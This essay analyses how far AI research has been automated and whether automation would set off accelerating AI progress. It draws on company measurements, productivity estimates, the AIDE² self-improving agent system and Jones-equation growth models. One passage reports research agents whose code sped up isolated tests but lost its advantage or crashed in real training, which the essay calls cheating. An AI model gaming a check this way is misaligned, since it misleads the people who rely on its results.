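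Amodei suggests thinking about these differences by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. Economists ask a similar question when they estimate how much extra output a business would get from one more worker or machine while everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

He lists five things that can limit progress when intelligence is abundant: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. The speed of the outside world is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose each round of research takes a time T for thinking and a time W for waiting on the experiment. If AI makes the thinking s times faster, the whole round speeds up by a factor of

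(T + W) / (T/s + W).

Suppose a cell biologist spends four weeks planning and analysing an experiment and four weeks growing the cells. Thinking ten times faster would make each round only 1.8 times faster, and even instant thinking would only double the speed. If an AI researcher spends the same four weeks thinking about an experiment that runs for eight hours, thinking ten times faster would make each round about nine times faster, and instant thinking would make it 85 times faster.

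The formula leaves out much of what intelligence can do, and Amodei is much more optimistic than it implies. A better scientist may need fewer rounds, run more experiments at once, or invent a method that makes the slow step unnecessary. His main example is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes, a delay that missing experiments don't fully explain.

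Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times more often, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to be done in sequence and each takes a minimum amount of time.

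These figures are guesses, as Amodei says. Hindsight also weakens the CRISPR example, because we already know that the idea worked. In the 1980s, biologists could have pursued many other ideas that seemed just as promising, and finding out which were wrong might have taken years of laboratory work. Still, the example shows that progress in biology depends on more than faster experiments, and that better reasoning could bring some discoveries forward by many years.

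Amodei applies the same idea to recursive self-improvement in a footnote. He says that AI will probably help to create more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what AI can do. On this view, those factors are a better guide to how fast science will go than how intelligent AI becomes.

### What robotic laboratories have changed

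When Amodei wrote the essay, he assumed that powerful AI would be able to control laboratory robots. Several research groups have since connected language models to such robots. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a small system that mixed dyes to match a target colour and measured each result without human help. It completed six sets of 48 experiments in just over 24 hours, or about five minutes per experiment. A language model needed fewer attempts than a standard optimisation method. Mixing dyes is easy and the result can be measured instantly, but the system shows that a chemistry experiment can be quicker than most experiments on AI.

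Biology has sped up too. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The language model GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients that make a protein outside living cells, robots in Ginkgo's laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. Once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, it took three rounds and two months to make the protein 40% more cheaply than the best earlier method. According to R&D World, the cost fell to $422 per gram and the whole project took six months.

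That is about a month per round, although scientists can measure the result of such a reaction on the same day. Most of the month must therefore have gone on things like planning, supplies and preparing the equipment, which better organisation could shorten. The finding covers only one protein and one way of making it, and people still had to handle the ingredients and improve the procedures.

Robots can also work through the night. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes and tests new materials about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the laboratory stops and alerts a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem remotely.

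Most automated laboratories can run only the procedures that engineers built them for. Bai and colleagues tried to change this with AI agents that build the set-up themselves. The agents simulate the laboratory from photographs, work out which skills the robots lack, practise in the simulation, then refine the delicate movements on the real equipment. After a person had supplied the initial information and approved the plan, the system made quantum dots by carrying out 236 liquid-handling commands and moving a plate through 19 robotic steps. If this works more widely, it will save engineers a lot of time, though the mixtures still had to be kept at 60 °C for eight hours.

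Even with faster experiments, researchers must also decide what the results mean. In 2023, the A-Lab's researchers reported that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the researchers' paper in *Nature* now carries a correction. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes from this dispute that researchers who run physical experiments can still misinterpret the results. Researchers who study AI can misread results too, but other people with enough chips can rerun the same code.

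Robotic laboratories are also harder to copy than software. Carnegie Mellon University's shared laboratory has 60,000 square feet of space and more than 80 major instruments, according to *The convergent laboratory* (2026). A second one would need its own space and instruments, whereas an AI company can start another copy of an automated researcher wherever it has unused chips.

### How sharp the contrast is

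AI research also has slow and expensive experiments. A three-month, full-size training run lasts about as long as the treatment in rentosertib's Phase 2a trial, and longer than most studies of cells. The contrast with the natural sciences therefore depends on how well small AI experiments predict the results of large ones.

Medicine also has small experiments, but they often mislead. Rentosertib's developers note that earlier targets for this lung disease did not lead to effective treatments. AI researchers can extrapolate across model sizes more reliably than doctors can extrapolate from mice to people, but they can be wrong too. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains when training uses a lot of compute but fairly small gains when it uses little. A researcher who tested it only on small models could have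 underestimated it.

Choices about what to work on are also hard to score in any field. Researchers can score a training method within hours, but they may not be able to score a decision to spend two years on a new kind of model that quickly, and they never score the alternatives they abandoned. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems are already better than human experts in some situations at predicting which research ideas will work. These predictions are easiest to check for ideas that are quick to test, so they provide less evidence about how well AI would make the most important choices. If people still made those choices, AI research would not be fully automated, even if AI did most of the daily work.

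Parts of the natural sciences are nearly as digital as AI research. Theoretical physicists work with equations and computer simulations, and computational chemists calculate the properties of molecules that nobody has made. OpenAI says that people can often evaluate ideas in mathematics and physics without touching the physical world. AI could take over much of this work about as soon as it takes over AI research, as its results in mathematics already suggest.

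Both fields ultimately depend on measurements. A physicist can check that a theory is consistent without learning whether it is true, and chemists use approximations for large molecules whose errors may show up only in the laboratory. The first premise is therefore doubtful for calculation and simulation. It is much more plausible for research that has to wait for living things, and most plausible for clinical trials. Chemistry in robotic laboratories falls in between, and its gap with AI research is narrowing.

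## How much of AI research has been automated so far

AI now does most of the coding in AI research and a growing share of the experiments, but people still make most of the decisions about what to study. The extent of automation is hard to sum up in one number because lines of code, working hours and finished tasks give very different estimates. Most of the numbers come from AI companies, and Toner and colleagues note that outsiders depend almost entirely on what the companies choose to release.

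### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That is 24.8 hours of coding-agent running time for each eight-hour human workday, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the total time people worked. The agents' total can exceed human working time because researchers run several agents at once, and the count includes agents that other agents start.

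Running time is a poor measure of research. If five agents each spend eight hours on the same bug, they add five agent-workdays, whether or not any of them fixes it. If a new model does the same work in half the time, agent-workdays fall by half, even though the model is better. The ratio does suggest that OpenAI thinks agents are worth a lot of money. Its median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days.

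OpenAI says it has built a "research intern" that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days. Humans would also supervise the automated researcher planned for March 2028, so reaching that goal would not fully automate AI research.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to check whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning makes up very little of the text the agents produce, far less than code. The number of experiments per researcher is the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's compute has also grown significantly, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

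By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to its June essay *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. But Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

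Both figures can be right, because writing the code for a project is only part of doing it. Claude may write all the code while the researcher still does much of the work by explaining each function, checking the code and asking for corrections.

AI's share of the code can rise without AI replacing any human work. Suppose a researcher who used to write 100 lines of code a day still writes them, but now also has Claude write 400 lines a day for charts and convenience tools that nobody would have built before. Claude then writes 80% of the code.

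The 26% figure is closer to what people mean by automation, and its growth over five months is remarkable. But we can't infer from it how soon AI could do the rest. Companies can hand over the easiest work first, so the remaining 74% probably includes the hardest tasks, such as deciding which projects to abandon.

Anthropic has tested whether Claude can make some of these decisions. Its staff looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude worked on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. They picked out 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models the session up to that moment, and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in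 November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%.

The comparison favoured the models, because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that wins 64% of the time after a weak human choice and 20% after a strong one beats researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their choices are weak. Claude's judgement was clearly improving, since all the models faced the same moments, but it was probably still worse than the researchers'.

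### Whether researchers get more done

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, tried to estimate by how much.

Kwa started with a formula that economists often use for work that needs two inputs. If a researcher produces M times as much code and the same amount of everything else, total research output is multiplied by

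U = M^β,

where β is the share of time that the researcher spent on coding before AI. Kwa assumes that this was half. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research. The gain is smaller than eightfold because researchers also have to think, read, plan experiments and talk to colleagues, and the formula assumes that AI doesn't help with any of this.

This formula allows extra code to make up for some of the other work. If research instead needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers would move the time they saved on coding to their other tasks, and even with instant coding they could at most double their output of both. Provided that researchers spend their time where it helps most, the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output rules out fixed proportions. Kwa tried a wide range of assumptions between these extremes and beyond them, and the answer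 stayed between about 2.75 and 2.9. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the answer falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

These calculations assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI may write longer code to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase is really about 4.4-fold, and researchers get only about twice as much done.

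Researchers may also be writing more code that hardly matters. According to a guess in a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, engineers could be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people now build things they would never have coded by hand, such as a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Coding with AI can also be fun, which is another reason to write more code than the research needs. Even so, Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree.

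Surveys of researchers give a higher figure. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the extra charts and tools. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. According to Kwa, METR's survey of engineers and researchers found about a twofold gain.

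People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In an early-2025 trial, METR randomly decided which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower on average. Both the tools and people's experience with them have improved a great deal since then, so the result is now mainly a warning about surveys. Developers have also become so attached to AI that METR could not run another randomised trial. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, recommends that Anthropic survey more people, frame its questions differently and offer more detailed answer options.

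Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't double the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on compute. In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. Estimates of the productivity gain needed for a doubling vary widely. A formula that Kwa borrows implies that researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times, and criticises an estimate from Anthropic that seems to imply about 40 times.

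Code review has also become a limit at Anthropic, because engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change, but Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

### Complete research projects

Agents do best when a computer can score their work. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with, so real training runs won't go 52 times faster.

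PostTrainBench covers a larger part of the work, the training a model gets after pretraining. An agent has a fixed amount of time to train small language models to do better on question-answering tests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) classes it among the tests in which agents pursue a narrow goal that a computer can check. AI companies do need this kind of work, but the benchmark's designers had already decided what to improve and how to measure it.

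Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in April 2026, when it asked them to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is an open problem in AI safety, but progress on it can be measured. The weak supervisor's own performance sets the bottom of the scale, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers sets the top. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

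Much AI research has no such scale, but human reviewers can judge it. In March 2026, *Nature* published a paper about an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the system's developers had submitted three papers, and one scored above the bar for acceptance.

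Passing peer review is weak evidence that a paper is good, even at the main conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. An AI company can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

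Kirgis and colleagues therefore ran what they call shadow evaluations. They gave AI agents the research questions from two papers that separate groups had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables receives unfamiliar kinds of data. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

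The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for experiments and full internet access. The authors rejected both papers. On the conference's six-point scale, the paper on personas got a 2 and the other got a 1.

The agents did the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. This surprised Kirgis's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also similar to the authors' own.

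The agents then gave up on those hypotheses too easily. The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but it settled on one after five hours. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, after small and unconvincing experiments, and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the problems the authors later complained about, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of doing better experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

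The AI reviewers' criticism suggests that AI may be better at recognising poor research than at fixing it. If so, companies could use AI reviewers to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The authors graded the papers knowing that AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both companies have since released stronger models, which might do better.

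It is also unclear how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic argues that great new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work Claude is already good at. If Anthropic is right, AI could take over most of the work that drives progress even if it still can't write a good conference paper.

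A more recent test also found that AI falls short of skilled employees. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, reports in its publications list, *Our latest work*, that it tried six models on its staff's real tasks in November 2026. None of them, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's staff analyse AI rather than build it, so this is only indirect evidence about work inside AI companies.

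Such tests cover few projects because expert graders are expensive. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a cheaper test with 15 open problems, each proposed as a next step by the author of an earlier scientific paper. An AI judge examines the agent's paper, code and logs, then answers specific questions based on the scientists' conditions for success. Adding more problems would make the results depend less on luck, as long as the judge is reliable.

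### An agent that improves research agents

An AI system could be an excellent researcher without getting any better at improving AI. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that develops research agents, looked directly for recursive improvement. They built a system called AIDE² in which one agent rewrites another's code.

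The agent being improved gets existing code and tries to raise the code's score on some measure, such as the accuracy of a model. Each task has a fixed budget, so the agent can't get a higher score by spending more. When the budget runs out, the agent submits its best solution, and AIDE² scores it on data the agent has never seen. The agent's grade is the average of these scores across all the tasks. A second agent reads the grades of earlier versions and proposes a rewrite of the first agent. If the rewritten agent gets a higher grade than the best so far, it becomes the version to improve next.

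AIDE² changes only the harness, the code around a language model that controls what the model reads, which solution it works on and how it checks the results. The language models stayed the same throughout. The agent that did the tasks used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the agent that rewrote the harness used Claude Opus 4.7.

In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two other runs kept only two and four rewrites, so the best-known run was also the most successful. The hidden scores mattered because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran successfully had beaten the current best on the scores the agents could see.

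Some of the improvements are easy to understand. The original agent always worked on whichever solution had the highest score, so it could spend its whole budget refining one idea. The final version divides its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution so far. The original agent also reread its entire history each time it called the language model. The final version reads a short summary instead, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks and left more money for trying new solutions.

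Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in choosing the rewrites.

| Benchmark and measure | Original agent | Final agent | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, performance in programming contests | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench, average percentile in machine learning competitions | 67.8 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-Bench, average improvement on machine learning research tasks | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
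| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecasting skill | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the original on all four. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear only in the programming contests. The two are practically tied on the machine learning benchmarks. The weather result comes from three attempts at a single task, and the human-built agent's results on that task varied widely. The new harness may also matter less with a better language model. When Srikanth and colleagues used Anthropic's Fable 5, the final agent still did better than the original in the programming contests, but there was no clear difference in the machine learning competitions.

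The final agent also cheated less on a separate set of tasks, in which agents had to speed up small pieces of code used in training. In 55% of cases, the original agent's code looked fast in an isolated test but lost most of its advantage, or crashed, in real training. The rate was 39% for the human-built agent and 32% for the final one.

These results show that AI can improve a research agent, but not that the improved agent is better at making further improvements. Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting over the eight days, and it did not itself improve. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each rewrite started from the previous successful one.

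A higher benchmark score does not prove that an agent is better at AI research. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that earlier systems for self-editing agents favoured the versions with the best coding scores, on the assumption that these would lead to the best later changes. That assumption could be wrong, because an agent might be very good at programming contests but poor at redesigning an agent.

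Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call the ignition test. They put the best agent from the first 50 steps of the main run in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Each got three attempts of 50 steps to improve the same agent. The average final grade was 0.780 with the AI-improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The AI-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three attempts are too few to rule out chance, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

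There is no good evidence yet that AIDE² made an agent better at improving agents than the one that produced it. Still, matching the human-built agent would be impressive, since people had worked on it for two years. Nobody put the original agent in charge of the rewriting, so we don't know whether it would have done worse than its improved descendant. If it would have done worse, the rewrites did produce a better improver, even though the improved agent only matched Weco's own.

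The final grades may also be similar because they are near the limit of what a better harness can achieve with Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks. The main run and both sides of the ignition test all ended close to 0.78. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a general problem of this kind, in which self-improving agents stall once they have learned all they can from a fixed test. If there is such a limit here, a better rewriter would reach it sooner but finish with much the same grade, so the difference between 20 steps and 40 would matter more than the final grades. Settling the question would take many more runs, which Srikanth and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive.

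## When automated research would accelerate AI progress

Even if AIDE² or some other system eventually produces an agent that is better at improving agents, AI progress would keep speeding up only if such improvements outpaced the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. The economist Charles Jones published an equation for this balance in 1995. He wrote it for the whole economy, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but the equation has since become the standard way to think about the second premise, that automating AI research would greatly accelerate AI progress.

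### The Jones equation

Applied to AI, the equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that depends on the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would improve algorithms twice as fast. It is usually lower because some researchers try the same idea at the same time or have to wait for each other's results. Forethought suggests 0.75 as a conservative figure for research in general, which means that 100 times as much effort speeds up progress only about 30-fold. It expects λ to be closer to 1 for AI researchers, because the millionth copy of an AI system is as able as the first, whereas a human field that grows quickly may have to hire less able people. But copies of the same system may all have the same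 ideas, which would lower λ.

The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency:

(dA/dt)/A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β).

If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate a fixed staff can achieve by about a quarter. Researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that AI researchers have already used up.

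A company with a fixed human staff would therefore progress more slowly every year. AI companies have avoided this so far by adding researchers and compute. For efficiency to keep growing at a constant rate, the growth rate of research labour times λ must equal the growth rate of efficiency times β. Rearranging this gives the return to research:

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research labour.

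If r is 1.5, research labour that grows by 10% a year can sustain efficiency growth of 15% a year. The parameter r is useful because we can estimate it from the history of human research, before AI has automated any research.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, C. If better algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers of equal skill, then research labour is L = C × A. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

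dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β),

and the growth rate of efficiency is now δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). A gain in efficiency helps by adding researchers, which is where λ comes from, and hurts by using up an idea, which is where β comes from. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency improves. This is the same as saying that r is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if r is less than 1, it slows down.

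The letter r has two meanings in the literature. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which is better called the growth exponent. Both quantities equal 1 at the threshold and exceed 1 when progress accelerates, but they usually differ. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, for example, r is 1.5 but the growth exponent is 1.2.

The equation also shows how quickly the pace changes. If efficiency starts out growing at a rate g, the time it takes for this rate to become m times as high is

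(1 − 1/m) / ((λ − β) × g).

Suppose efficiency initially triples each year, so g is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, the growth rate is ten times as high after 0.9 / (0.2 × 1.1), or about 4.1 years. If we swap the exponents, so that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, the growth rate halves in about 4.6 years. The table shows how far efficiency has improved by then, with steady growth for comparison.

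| Years after full automation | Accelerating (r = 1.5) | Steady (r = 1) | Slowing (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 2 | 18-fold | 9-fold | 6-fold |
| 3 | 220-fold | 27-fold | 13-fold |
| 4 | 38,000-fold | 81-fold | 23-fold |

After a year, it would be hard to tell which of these was happening, because estimates of algorithmic efficiency aren't accurate enough to reliably distinguish 3.5-fold from 2.7-fold. Two years later, the accelerating company would be far ahead. Anyone who waits for clear proof of acceleration may therefore have little time left to act.

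The accelerating case also requires that efficiency can still improve a great deal. If r stays at 1.5 throughout, efficiency has to improve 100,000-fold for the growth rate to rise tenfold. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

### The jump at the start

Both cases assume that progress on the first day after full automation is no faster than before, which is probably wrong. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's compute could do as much work each day as about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

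If an AI company went from 2,000 human researchers to the equivalent of 2 million, the Jones equation predicts that progress would be 63 times as fast with a λ of 0.6, and still 16 times as fast with a λ of 0.4. Both figures exclude any feedback and hold whether r is above or below 1.

These numbers are too high to take literally. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object that the Jones equation puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. It implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a model that includes such a limit. The limit adds another unknown, so we can no longer tell from past growth rates alone whether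 progress would explode.

There is also some direct evidence that adding AI labour eventually stops helping. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Extra spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. The test covered only one kind of task, the agents' results came from a single run, and better agents might do better.

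Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, assumes a much smaller jump. It estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months and guesses that full automation might shorten this to a month or two. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would improve about 30-fold in less than a year, even though progress would be slowing throughout. Automation could therefore greatly accelerate AI progress for a while even if the feedback loop didn't sustain itself.

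### Estimates of the return to research

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. r is about 0.63 if each doubling of efficiency takes three times as much research as the last, and about 1.7 if it takes one and a half times as much.

To estimate r, researchers need to know how quickly algorithms improved and how quickly research effort grew. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in a field as a rough measure of effort and combined it with existing estimates of software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. Eth and Davidson collected earlier estimates by Epoch AI, some for older kinds of software.

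| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Computer vision | Eth and Davidson | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | Eth and Davidson | 1.6 | Not given |
| Linear programming | Eth and Davidson | 1.1 | Not given |
| Computer chess | Eth and Davidson | 0.8 | Not given |

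Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The range for language models, the most relevant field, is entirely above 1. But paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. They leave out ideas from other fields, such as a computer vision technique that language models now rely on, and work that companies never publish. The true r is higher than the estimate if this missing effort grew more slowly than the number of papers, and lower if it grew faster.

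Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. The company's compute spending grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while algorithmic efficiency grew at 1.1. They gave compute a weight of two thirds because that is about its share of research spending. Total research effort then grew at about 1.15 a year, which makes r about 0.96. The estimate of r for the same field is therefore either 1.9 or slightly less than 1, depending on how we measure effort.

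They also calculate that all of their estimates would fall below 1 if fixed compute for experiments held research back as much as this weight implies.

The measure of efficiency is another problem. Most estimates of r use the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to operate each one. Tadepalli relies mainly on operating compute, estimated from how quickly the compute needed for a given score on a test of science questions has fallen. After combining this with three estimates based on training, Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year. The staff of leading AI companies grew by 0.86 a year, so r is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. This calculation leaves out the growth in compute for experiments, and including it would lower r.

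Other omissions could make r higher. Most estimates ignore improvements to models after pretraining, and none accounts well for the quality of researchers. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little, which suggests that the number of researchers leaves out much of what matters. If smarter AI systems are worth more than the extra copies a company could run instead, the feedback loop is stronger than these figures imply. The historical record makes an r above 1 plausible but doesn't rule out a lower value.

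### How soon progress could be ten times as fast

Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

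A tenfold growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of progress in training. The nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 is strange, because it means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, progress takes about 23 months to reach ten times today's pace. With Forethought's λ of 0.75, it takes two and a half years.

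The starting pace also affects the timing. A doubling every 4.5 months is more than a sixfold improvement each year, much faster than the tripling many other estimates assume. With a tripling, a λ of 0.75 and r still at 1.4, the tenfold pace is about four years away. The difference between a year and a half and four years is large for someone deciding whether science should wait. These figures exclude the jump at the start, which could bring the tenfold pace forward, and bottlenecks, which could delay or prevent it.

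### When people still do part of the work

Tadepalli's model doesn't require AI research to be fully automated, which it isn't yet. The model divides the research into tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can then speed up research by becoming more efficient, so that the same chips do more work, or more capable, so that it takes over tasks from people.

Tadepalli shows that acceleration sustains itself only if AI both becomes cheaper and learns new tasks. If AI becomes cheaper without learning new tasks, research is eventually limited by the people who do the remaining work. The company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks if AI learns them without becoming cheaper. Each kind of progress therefore has its own return, and both returns must be above 1. The return for efficiency is the 1.07 above, and Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability.

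The capability estimate comes from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

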